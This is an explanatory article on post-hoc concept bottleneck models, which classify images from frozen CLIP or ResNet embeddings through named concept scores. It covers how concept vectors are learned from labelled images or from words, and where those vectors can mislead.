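# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: classifying images from frozen embeddings through named concepts

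## What is a post-hoc concept bottleneck, and what problem does it solve?

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns a trained image network into a classifier that people can interpret, without changing the network. For each image, the network outputs a long list of numbers, which the method converts into scores for named concepts such as "stripes" or "snow". A small classifier then predicts the image's class from those scores alone. It is called "post-hoc" because the concepts are added only after the network is trained. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) introduced the method to fix an older design that needs the concepts during training.

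Skin cancer diagnosis shows why this is useful. To judge whether a skin tumour is malignant, dermatologists look for visual patterns such as the blue-whitish veil, a patch of blue under a pale haze that can be a sign of melanoma. An ordinary network outputs only "malignant" and a probability, which gives the doctor no visual pattern to check. A concept bottleneck also outputs a high score for blue-whitish veil, so the doctor can look for one in the lesion. This helps only if the score depends on whether the image contains a veil, which the score's name does not guarantee.

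### Embeddings, linear probes and CLIP

An image classifier passes an image through many layers of computation. The last layer usually computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest sum. These inputs are the embedding of the image, written f(x) for an image x, and the part of the network that produces them is the backbone. An embedding of d numbers is a point, or an arrow from the origin, in d-dimensional space. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, d is 2,048.

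The coordinates of that space have no names. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe this difficulty as a mismatch between the machine's space, whose axes are activations, and the space people think in, whose axes are concepts. They treat an interpretation as a map from the first space to the second. Concept bottlenecks use a simple map in which each concept corresponds to a direction in the embedding space.

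A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to an embedding to find out what information it contains. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate probe to the numbers at each of many layers, leaving the network itself unchanged. In a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94% at an early layer to 31% at the last one they probed. Late embeddings therefore hold the class in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. A probe can also be fitted to a concept, such as "striped" versus "not striped". For concept bottlenecks, a linear classifier trained to predict the class directly from the embeddings gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost by going through concepts.

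CLIP, a model from OpenAI, embeds text as well as images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. At each training step, the encoders embed a batch of N = 32,768 images and their N texts. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

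The result is one space in which a picture of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" have similar embeddings. To classify a picture, CLIP embeds the name of every class and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. As Radford and colleagues point out, this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder instead of from labelled examples. It reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of that dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. A text encoder that can supply a vector for the class "dog" can presumably supply one for "whiskers" too, and post-hoc bottlenecks use this ability.

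### The original concept bottleneck model

The older design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which revived an idea from the computer vision of the 2000s. Each training example consists of an image, a list of the concepts it shows, and its class. For skin lesions, these would be a photograph, a yes or no for each pattern (such as blue-whitish veil), and the diagnosis. One part of the model learns to predict the concepts from the image. Another part learns to predict the class from the concepts alone, which makes them a bottleneck between the image and the class.

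Koh and colleagues tried the design on two tasks. One was grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was telling apart 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The design is attractive because a user can overrule a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the scan, she can change that value and the model recomputes its grade. In a simulation of such corrections, replacing the model's values for two concepts with the true ones cut the typical error on the knee task from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

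Koh and colleagues also found some evidence that concepts protect against misleading cues. They pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, while the bottleneck models still misclassified 48 to 50%. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts are chosen and on what changes between training and test.

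Yuksekgonul and colleagues set out to remove three limits of this design, and the limits are not equally firm.

The clearest problem is the need for data. Every training image must come with concept labels, and few datasets outside the bird collection have them. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, still lists the source of the concepts as one of the field's two central challenges.

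Yuksekgonul and colleagues also list accuracy as a challenge, writing that concept bottlenecks often fall short of an unrestricted network. On the knee X-rays of Koh and colleagues, however, the best bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard one (an error of 0.418 against 0.441). On the birds they did worse, getting 20 to 24% of the species wrong against 17.5%. According to Knab and colleagues, a bottleneck loses nothing only if the concepts contain everything in the image that bears on the class. The knee task comes close to meeting this condition because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. A list of concepts for everyday photographs will usually leave out something relevant.

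The last limit is that overruling a concept corrects the prediction for one image but leaves the model unchanged. Suppose every table in the training set had a dog beside it, so the model learned to treat dogs as evidence for tables. A user would have to correct each affected image separately. Yuksekgonul and colleagues wanted to change the model for every image at once by editing the weight that connects "dog" to "table". Such edits seem to be something the developers of the older design had not explored, rather than something the design prevents, since the bird model of Koh and colleagues also ends in a single linear layer whose weights could be edited.

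### The pipeline in four steps

The post-hoc version changes the order of work. The network comes first and the concepts later.

1. Freeze the backbone. Take a trained network, for instance CLIP's image encoder or a ResNet without its last layer, and keep all its weights fixed, so that it maps each image x to its embedding f(x).
2. Build the concept bank. Choose the concepts and find for each a concept vector c_i, a direction in embedding space, either from example images with and without the concept or from the concept's name by way of a text encoder. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix C.
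3. Score the embedding. Measure how strongly f(x) points along each concept vector, which gives one concept score per concept.
4. Train the head. Fit a small classifier, usually a linear one with many of its weights at zero, to predict the task's labels from the concept scores alone.

For skin lesions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues started from a network that other researchers had already trained to separate benign from malignant lesions. They took eight concepts, including the blue-whitish veil, from a different collection of skin images, so the task's own images needed no concept labels. The head therefore uses eight numbers for each lesion, and a dermatologist can read every weight in it. This plain version is called PCBM. Where the concepts leave out too much information, a hybrid version, PCBM-h, adds a residual classifier that uses the embedding directly and recovers some of the lost accuracy.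 Others have since built variants, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "post-hoc CBM" for the whole family and "PCBM" for the 2022 model.

A frozen backbone may not encode the concepts well. The original design trains one layer of the network to line up with the concepts, but a frozen backbone has had no such training, and a concept vector cannot recover information that the embeddings lack. Before post-hoc bottlenecks existed, Koh and colleagues tested how well linear probes could predict concepts from standard networks trained without concept labels. On the bird images, the probes got 9% of the concept labels wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. On the knee images, the average concept error was 0.68 for the probes and 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Each of those standard networks had learned a single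 narrow task, and a backbone with CLIP's broad training may well encode more concepts in a form that linear probes can read. The method still assumes that the embeddings already encode the concepts, so users need to check this for each backbone.

### Replacing a classifier is different from explaining it

In interpretability research, "post-hoc" usually describes methods that explain a finished model without changing its decisions, so the word can mislead here. Kim and colleagues present a choice between building a model that is interpretable from the start and analyzing one that already works. Their method, TCAV, does the latter. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" output, TCAV computes how that output changes when the network's internal activations move a tiny step in the direction for "striped". It reports the share of zebra images for which the output goes up. Because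 TCAV leaves the classifier unchanged, the result describes the original classifier.

A PCBM uses the concept directions from TCAV to build a new classifier with its own decision rule. Its head replaces the last layer of the original network, if there is one, and learns from the true labels of the task rather than the original classifier's outputs. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, discuss PCBMs under the heading of post hoc explanations, but they also note that the interpretable classifier does the classifying, which is the more useful description.

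The two rules can differ a great deal. With plain linear scoring, each concept score is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and the head takes a weighted sum of those scores. Together they form a linear classifier on the embedding in which each class's weight vector must be a weighted sum of the concept vectors. The original last layer had no such restriction. It might have relied on a direction at right angles to every vector in the bank, perhaps a trace of the ruler that clinics often photograph beside a lesion. The head cannot use that direction, and its weights would not show that the original layer did.

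A PCBM can be as accurate as the original model without making the same predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images can disagree on as many as 20% of them, if their mistakes fall on different images. PCBM-h doesn't guarantee matching predictions either, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted its residual classifier to the task's labels as well. In several of their experiments, there was also no finished classifier to explain. The "original model" was a linear probe that they fitted themselves for CIFAR and COCO-Stuff, two collections of everyday images, and for one of the two sets of skin lesions. For the bird task and the other set of skin lesions, it was a network that others had already trained for the task.

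To build an interpretable substitute for an existing classifier, one has to train it on that classifier's outputs. *SurroCBM* (2023) formally requires fidelity, meaning that predictions from the concepts must closely mimic those of the black box, the opaque model under study. Ghosh and colleagues also fit an interpretable model to the black box's outputs, using the images that suit that model. They then treat what is left unexplained as the next black box and repeat until the interpretable models cover at least 90% of the images or the remainder becomes too inaccurate to continue. Even when two models' predictions match closely, the models can reach them for different reasons.

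Another method keeps the original decision rule. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) use a small set of images with concept labels to train a probe that predicts concepts from a network's internal activations. A user then specifies what the concept values should be for an image. An optimiser looks for activations close to the original ones from which the probe would predict those values, and the rest of the original network runs on the altered activations. Any change in the diagnosis therefore comes from the original decision rule, although the quality of the result depends on the probe's accuracy.

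A hospital that is free to switch models can therefore adopt a PCBM and read its weights to see how it classifies images from their embeddings, though the backbone that produces those embeddings stays as opaque as before. The PCBM reveals much less about why last year's classifier flagged a particular patient. Both models use the same embedding, so if a concept score does track blue-whitish veils, information about veils was also available to the old classifier. TCAV or edits like those of Laguna and colleagues could test whether the old classifier used that information.

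## How are concept vectors learned from labelled images?

A score for blue-whitish veils can be no better than the concept vector used to compute it. Kim and colleagues developed the standard method for finding such a vector for use in TCAV, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues adopted it for their post-hoc bottleneck. The method starts from images that people have labelled as showing or not showing the concept. Kim and colleagues called the resulting vector a concept activation vector, or CAV.

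### From example images to a direction

Learning a vector for the concept "stripes" starts with collecting positive images, which show stripes, and negative images, which don't. The frozen backbone turns each image into an embedding, giving two sets of points in d-dimensional space.

The next step is to fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, placed so that the gap to the nearest points on either side is as wide as possible. The boundary consists of all points a for which

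w · a + b = 0,

where w is a vector of d numbers, b is a single number, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. Points for which w · a + b is positive lie on the striped side. If the clouds overlap, the SVM accepts some points on the wrong side. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, a study of how CAVs can mislead, put the typical accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95%.

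Finally, a PCBM keeps w as the concept vector c_i and discards b. For any two points a and a′ on the boundary, w · (a − a′) = 0, so w is at right angles to the boundary (its "normal"). Moving an embedding along w raises the SVM's output more than moving it the same distance in any other direction, while moving it parallel to the boundary doesn't change the output. Without b, the concept scores rank images from less to more striped but have no cut-off above which an image counts as striped.

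The SVM's accuracy also serves as a check on the network. If the SVM cannot tell striped images from others, Kim and colleagues conclude that the network has not learned the concept. This accuracy needs to be measured on images that were not used to fit the SVM, because with 100 images and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, some flat boundary will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random.

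### The published concept banks

Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept. For everyday photographs, they took 170 concepts from the Broden dataset, including objects ("dog"), settings ("snow"), textures ("stripes") and image qualities ("blurriness"). For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from Derm7pt, a collection of lesion images with expert labels for clinical patterns. For birds, they used the 112 attributes from CUB, the bird collection that Koh and colleagues also used.

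Only the bird concepts came from the task's own training images. The CIFAR and COCO-Stuff tasks used vectors learned from Broden, and both skin tasks used vectors learned from Derm7pt, even though none of the task datasets had the required concept labels. Reusing vectors in this way is the main practical gain over the original design. At 100 images per concept, Broden's 170 concepts need at most 17,000 labels, however large the task is, while labelling CIFAR's 50,000 training images for the same concepts would take 8.5 million. Reuse is only worthwhile if a concept looks much the same in both datasets.

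The bird labels are the same for every photograph of a species. CUB originally had 312 attributes, and a single crowdworker supplied each annotation. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was given that label, even in a photograph where the wings were hidden. A vector learned from such labels can pick up anything that the black-winged species have in common, not just wing colour.

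### Other ways to find the direction

An SVM is not the only way to get from two clouds of points to a direction. The simplest alternative is to subtract the average negative embedding from the average positive one. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, developed this idea into a replacement for the SVM. Their vector points from the mean of all the images to the mean μ_c of the concept images. With equally many positives and negatives, the overall mean is (μ_c + μ_r)/2, where μ_r is the mean of the negatives. The vector is therefore

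μ_c − (μ_c + μ_r)/2 = (μ_c − μ_r)/2,

which is half the difference of the two means, and FastCAV rescales it to length 1. There is nothing to optimise.

The difference of means ignores how widely the embeddings vary within each group. An older method, Fisher's linear discriminant, corrects for this by using Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with within-group variances of 4 and 1, and striped images average 1 higher than the others in both. The difference of means is (1, 1), whereas Fisher's direction is (0.25, 1), which relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate. If the variation is the same in every direction, the two methods give the same direction.

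A 1999 result showed that Fisher's method gives the same direction as an SVM if it uses only the support vectors, the examples that determine where the SVM's boundary lies. In very high dimensions, most examples are support vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random images were support vectors in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. So if both groups follow Gaussian distributions with equal variation in all directions, FastCAV and the SVM should find nearly the same vector. The researchers call these assumptions strong and expect them to fail in practice, so the match has to be tested by experiment.

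The main FastCAV experiment covered eight networks and 48 visual patterns from Broden. Each fit used 60 concept images and 60 random ImageNet photographs, and was repeated with 30 different random sets. FastCAV was 46 times faster than the SVM on average and 64 times faster at best. The cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors, averaged over each network's layers, ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. In the layer just before the classifier, which is closest to what a PCBM uses, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.89.

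They also compared other linear methods. Logistic regression estimates the probability that the concept is present, and ridge classification fits the labels by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The table below gives the results for ResNet-50, averaged over its layers. The last column is the cosine similarity between vectors for the same concept when only the random negatives change.

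| Method | Accuracy on new images | Similarity between refits |
|---|---|---|
| FastCAV (difference of means) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Linear SVM | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ridge classification | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Fisher's discriminant probably does badly because 120 images are far too few to estimate how 100,000 or more numbers vary together. The other methods have similar average accuracy, but they sometimes fail on individual concepts. In one layer of a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% accuracy on a concept for which FastCAV reached 55%, barely better than guessing. Gaps of more than 25 percentage points occurred for 2.8% of the vectors, and FastCAV was more accurate in most of those cases.

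Speed matters less for a PCBM than in this experiment because a PCBM usually uses a shorter embedding. The ResNet-50 layer in the experiment outputs 100,352 numbers, 2,048 for each of 49 positions in the image. The usual embedding averages over the positions and keeps 2,048. An SVM took about 14 seconds per concept on the full layer, and its training time grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so it should take well under a second on the shorter embedding. The results in the last column of the table are a better reason than speed to consider FastCAV or logistic regression.

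### What the negative images contribute

An SVM similarity of 0.40 means that two vectors for the same concept, learned from the same positive images but different random negatives, were about 66 degrees apart. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the similarity fell to 0.19, or 79 degrees. FastCAV and SVM vectors in that layer had a similarity of 0.78, apparently when fitted to the same images, so changing the negatives altered the SVM's vector more than changing the method did. Some of that change came from randomness in the SVM's fitting. A shorter embedding may give steadier vectors, but the PCBM recipe fits only one vector per concept, and how much a vector would change on refitting can't be measured from a single fit.

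FastCAV is steadier partly because its vector is the difference of two means, and the positive mean came from the same 60 images every time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the vector would change with a new set of striped images.

The choice of negative images can also systematically change what a concept vector represents, because the vector captures whatever distinguishes the positives from the negatives, even if it isn't part of the labelled concept. In the FastCAV experiment, the positives came from Broden and the negatives from ImageNet, so part of the high accuracy may come from differences between the two datasets.

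Nicolson and colleagues found a clear case of changed meaning in the skin concepts from Derm7pt, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues also used. Derm7pt labels many patterns as regular, irregular or absent. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma, then fitted CAVs with 70 images per concept. With random lesions as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. With negatives that experts had labelled "absent", accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%.

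The more accurate vectors, learned with "absent" negatives, had a different problem. The vector for regular vascular structures had a positive similarity (0.11) to the vector for irregular ones, although the two concepts are opposites and their vectors should point in different directions. Its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

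Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives are responsible, and the difference of means illustrates why. If the average embedding of a lesion with regular vessels is the sum of a plain lesion, the presence of vessels and their regularity, then subtracting the average embedding of a lesion without vessels leaves "vessels plus regularity". The same subtraction for irregular vessels leaves "vessels plus irregularity". Both vectors therefore include "vessels", though neither concept's name refers to the presence of vessels alone. Using lesions with irregular vessels as the negatives for those with regular vessels would isolate regularity.

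Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support a meaningful TCAV analysis. Their accuracy figures do not apply to the PCBM for skin lesions, which uses a different backbone. But that PCBM also has separate concepts for typical and atypical pigment networks and for regular and irregular streaks, so a dermatologist who reads its weights needs to know which negative examples were used to learn each vector.

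Random images can make better negatives than images known to lack the concept. When Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted CAVs for findings in chest X-rays, they also tried negatives whose radiology reports explicitly ruled the finding out. These gave lower accuracy than random X-rays with all three fitting methods they compared. They had expected the opposite and suspected a problem with how they had sampled the negatives.

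### Concepts that occur together

Some pairs of concepts are hard to separate because they appear in the same images. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV "entangled" with a second concept if images that show the second concept also score higher along the CAV. To study this, they generated images of simple shapes with different colours and textures, and trained a network on each of three versions of the dataset. In the first version, every combination was equally common. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were.

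The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two "red" vectors from separate fits. No method could have separated the two concepts there, because every image that showed one also showed the other.

The second version is closer to ordinary photographs, where snow often comes with skis but not always. In this version, the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, a class for which colour is irrelevant. TCAV nevertheless scored "red" as strongly supporting the class. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used redness, and attribute the result to the overlap between the vectors.

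In a PCBM, the same overlap would affect the weights. If the scores for "red" and "triangle" rise and fall together, a sparse head can put its weight on either one with little loss of accuracy, and a user might read a positive weight on "red" as evidence that the model relies on colour. The overlap comes partly from the example images, because in the second version every positive image for "red" showed only triangles. Using triangles of other colours as negatives should remove much of that overlap. The backbone may also contribute if it learned to represent the two concepts similarly during training, which better example images would not change.

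Entanglement can also be negative. In the shapes data each object has one colour, and the vector for "red" often pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so a high score for "red" also means "not blue" and "not green". This does little harm when the colours exclude each other, but it can mislead when a photograph contains both a red car and a blue one.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the cosine similarity between concept vectors and checking that related concepts have the expected relationship. They list the PCBM paper among those that could have benefited from this check. For the 170 Broden concepts, a computer can compare all 14,365 pairs almost instantly.

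### What a frozen backbone may fail to encode

If the embedding lacks a concept, choosing the images and fitting method carefully cannot make up for it. Koh and colleagues found that linear probes on ordinary networks predicted concepts less accurately than bottleneck models did, which gives an idea of how large this problem can be.

The probes' 9% error rate on the birds is misleadingly low, because most birds lack most attributes and a probe can get a low error by answering "absent" nearly every time. The F1 score reduces this problem by combining the proportion of reported attributes that are really there with the proportion of real attributes that the probe reports. The probes averaged 0.77 and the bottleneck models 0.92. On the knee X-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. Squaring these correlations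 suggests that the probes accounted for roughly half of the variation in the radiologists' grades, and the bottleneck models for roughly 70%.

The knee result is stronger evidence than the bird result because Koh and colleagues tried probes at many layers of the knee network and reported the best, which used the output of the last convolutional block. For the birds they probed only one layer. It seems to have been a narrow layer of 112 numbers, included in the standard network to match the bottleneck model's design, and a probe on the wider layer before it might have done better. They also tested a self-explaining neural network, whose training encourages interpretable features without naming any concepts. Probes on that network did no better on the knees, with the same average error of 0.68.

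Koh and colleagues also objected that even an accurate probe cannot establish that the network uses the concept, because nobody knows how to change the network's activations so that only that concept changes. A PCBM largely avoids this difficulty because its head uses only the concept scores, so a user can change one score and see exactly how the prediction changes. But this test shows only the effect of the score, and if the concept vector is inaccurate, the score does not reliably show whether the concept is present.

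For a frozen backbone, the probe's accuracy limits how well any linear concept score can work, and the limit varies widely with the backbone and the concepts. In the FastCAV experiments, the SVM distinguished Broden patterns from random photographs with 98% accuracy in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 92% in the last layer of a large CLIP model. For chest X-ray findings, in a network trained on chest X-rays, three fitting methods all averaged between 71% and 72%. Since the method made almost no difference there, a user who wants better vectors for such findings probably needs better labels or a different backbone.

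## How are concept vectors made from words?

Labelled images are the main cost of learning concept vectors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this cost with CLIP, whose two encoders share one embedding space. To get a vector for stripes, they pass the word through the text encoder and keep the output:

c_stripes = f_text("stripes")

Making concept vectors from words requires no images or fitting. The text concept vectors become the rows of C, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. On the three tasks where Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the two methods, the PCBMs built from words were more accurate than those built from Broden's labelled images.

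In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, generally reproduced the claim that a PCBM needs no labelled concept dataset. They also tried the method on sound recordings, using the text encoder of AudioCLIP, which embeds audio, text and images.

A text vector depends on how people used the word in the captions that OpenAI collected. If those captions mostly mentioned snow together with skis, the vector for "snow" may reflect both. A user who finds that the CAV for "snow" overlaps with the one for "skis" can collect better examples, but a text vector has no positive or negative examples to change, so the user can only choose other words.

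### Why the two encoders must match

Concept vectors made from words can be used directly only if the backbone is the CLIP image encoder that was trained with the text encoder. CLIP comes in several versions, and text embeddings from one version aren't aligned with image embeddings from another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version for both.

CLIP's text and image embeddings match only because the two encoders were trained together. CLIP's text encoder was never trained with an ordinary ResNet-50 from ImageNet. The two usually output vectors of different lengths, so we can't take their dot product. Equal lengths would not help, because the coordinates of an embedding are arbitrary. Rotating all of a network's embeddings and the weights of its last layer in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the direction for stripes in one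 network to represent stripes in another.

### Choosing the words from ConceptNet

Someone still has to decide which words to encode. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took theirs from ConceptNet, an open database that links everyday words and phrases by named relations. They looked up the name of every class in a task and collected all the concepts linked to it by one of five relations:

- hasA: a cat has whiskers, four legs and sharp claws.
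- isA: a dog is an animal and a canine.
- partOf: a bumper and a roof are parts of a truck.
- HasProperty: this covers qualities such as colour.
- MadeOf: this covers materials.

The search gave 206 concepts for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (about 21 per class), 527 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 (about five per class) and 822 for the 20 classes of COCO-Stuff (about 41 per class). These ratios may differ partly because some classes share concepts and partly because ConceptNet describes some words more fully than others. The procedure does not ensure that each class gets enough concepts to distinguish it from similar classes.

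Another problem is that the isA relation can return near-synonyms of the class. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list the five concepts with the largest weights for each of a dozen COCO-Stuff classes. The five for "spoon" are "eating utensil", "utensil", "cutlery", "crockery" and "flatware", and those for "clock" include "timepiece".

A large weight on "timepiece" explains very little about why the model classified a photograph as a clock, because a user has to recognise the clock before she can judge whether the photograph shows a timepiece. "The dial", which is also on the list for clocks, gives her something to look for. The text encoder presumably gives "clock" and "timepiece" similar vectors, so a head that relies on "timepiece" does nearly the same thing as CLIP's usual classification, which compares the image with the class name itself. The model may be accurate, but the bottleneck has hardly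 broken the decision into parts.

Broader categories do less harm because they fit more than one class. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals, so "animal" can't identify a dog without other concepts, whereas "canine" fits only the dog. A user could screen the bank by computing the cosine similarity between each concept's text vector and each class name's vector, then dropping the concepts that are too similar to a class name.

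Later methods often get the words from a language model instead, but Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) point out in *Concepts from Representations* that these words often describe things no image shows, such as the taste of a food. Their method extracts recurring directions from CLIP's image embeddings, then uses a multimodal language model to name each direction by describing the images that score highest on it.

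### How wording changes the vector

Different phrases for the same concept give different vectors. The code that Yuksekgonul and colleagues released passes only the concept name to the text encoder, without specifying which meaning of an ambiguous word is intended. "Trunk" is one of the top five concepts for "car" in their COCO-Stuff model, but the same vector also covers the trunks of trees and elephants. "Coaster brake", a type of bicycle brake, is among the top five for "cup", probably because the word "coaster" appears with drinks in captions.

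The standard remedy is to put the name into a sentence. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) took templates such as "a photo of {}", which Radford and colleagues had written for classifying ImageNet with CLIP, and inserted each concept into them. They encoded every version and averaged the results, which should cancel some of the effect of each template's wording. For a setting such as "in a tree", they suggest using a general phrase ("a photo of an object in a tree") or averaging over many phrases that each name a different object.

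Short phrases can work well. When Moayeri and colleagues ranked ImageNet classes by their similarity to "red food", American lobster was among the highest, and the lowest-scoring photographs within that class showed uncooked lobsters. Longer phrases were less reliable. Some words in a phrase had much more influence than others, and CLIP's text encoder often produced vectors that did not reflect a negation. To find skis without snow or people, the researchers had to encode "skis", "snow" and "human" separately and keep the images that scored high for "skis" and low for "snow" and "human".

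A PCBM can treat negation in the same way, since a negative weight on "snow" already favours a class when snow is absent. Adding "no snow" to the bank would be a mistake, because its vector might point in nearly the same direction as the one for "snow".

Gong and colleagues measured how much wording matters, although for class names instead of concepts. They classified 11 collections of images with a large version of CLIP, first with a plain prompt and then with CuPL, in which a language model writes descriptions of each class. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the collections and the average over all 11. The last column is for a linear probe trained on labelled images.

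| Images | Plain prompt | Written descriptions | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6 | 95.8 | 98.1 |
| Textures | 57.1 | 62.7 | 81.7 |
| Satellite photographs | 64.9 | 71.9 | 95.0 |
| Aircraft models | 31.8 | 35.4 | 64.0 |
| Skin lesions | 58.2 | 57.9 | 83.2 |
| Average of all 11 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 87.4 |

Better wording improved accuracy by more than five points on textures and by seven on satellite photographs, but made little difference on CIFAR-10, where the plain names already worked. The texture result is the most relevant to concept banks, because the classes are words like "striped" that could serve as concepts.

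### Text vectors for other backbones

A hospital or a factory may already have a good image network that has nothing to do with CLIP. Moayeri and colleagues found that a simple map can often connect such a network to CLIP's space. They ran ImageNet's training images through both the network and CLIP's image encoder, which gave two embeddings for every image, f(x) and f_CLIP(x). They then fitted a matrix W and a vector b that minimise the average of

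‖Wᵀf(x) + b − f_CLIP(x)‖²

over the images. This is ordinary linear regression, with the network's embedding as input and CLIP's as the target. It needs no captions or concept labels, and a user has to do it only once per backbone, however many concepts she adds later.

Some algebra shows what the map does to a text vector t. The dot product of t with the mapped embedding is

t · (Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wt) · f(x) + t · b.

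The last term is the same for every image. Wt is a list of d numbers, one for each coordinate of the original embedding, so it can serve as a concept vector in the backbone's own space, much like a CAV. (Moayeri and colleagues used cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of the mapped embedding.)

They used only linear maps to limit what the mapping itself could add, since a more flexible map could learn to recognise concepts that the backbone had missed. Across the many pairs of networks they tried, the linear map often accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the target embeddings.

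Moayeri and colleagues then used text vectors to classify images with networks trained only on ImageNet. Self-supervised vision transformers, which had learned without class labels, sorted images into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most of the networks even recognised colours better than CLIP did, but most did only slightly better than guessing on handwritten digits. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that these networks never learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since this is of little use on ImageNet, in which case different wording would not have helped.

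They also built a concept bottleneck from a ResNet-50 and the names of 28 attributes in RIVAL10, a collection of everyday images. RIVAL10 comes with attribute labels, which they used only to check the scores. The AUROC was 0.8, meaning that an image with an attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. The AUROC was below 0.75 for roughly eight attributes. Class accuracy was still 93.8%, close to the 94.5% that a linear classifier reached from the true attribute labels, so these weaker attributes could not be detected from class accuracy alone.

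*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of map to connect a classifier's features with CLIP, then picks the phrases that best describe the features behind a prediction.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) objects that relying on CLIP for another network's concepts leads users to interpret that network through CLIP's notion of similarity instead of the network's own. This objection targets methods that use CLIP to label images with concepts, but it partly applies to alignment too. All the information in a mapped embedding comes from the backbone, as the digit results suggest, but CLIP determines which direction gets which name. If CLIP confuses two concepts, the map will tend to reproduce that confusion.

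### Changing the concepts after training

A PCBM user who replaces the concept bank has to fit a new head to labelled images. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) introduces OpenCBM, which avoids this step. OpenCBM trains a new image network rather than using a frozen backbone. The network learns to classify the training images while keeping each image's embedding close in direction to the average CLIP embedding of the training images in its class. This roughly aligns the new network's embedding space with CLIP's.

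After training, each class c has a weight vector v_c in that space. A user supplies any k concepts, with text vectors t_1 to t_k, and a least-squares fit finds the weights α_c1 to α_ck for which

α_c1 t_1 + … + α_ck t_k

comes closest to v_c. The weights show how much each concept counts towards the class. Trying different concepts means solving this small problem again, with no images and no retraining. The same step should work for a linear probe on frozen CLIP embeddings, since its class weights also lie in CLIP's space. Tan and colleagues preferred a trainable network because it was more accurate on the bird photographs (83.3% against 75.5% for such a probe).

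If the chosen concepts can't fully reproduce v_c, OpenCBM can search a larger list for the concept whose vector is most closely aligned with the remainder, subtract that concept's contribution and repeat. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, one of the first concepts this search found was "melodious song". A photograph can't show a song, so the phrase is associated with the species but isn't a visible feature that the network detects.

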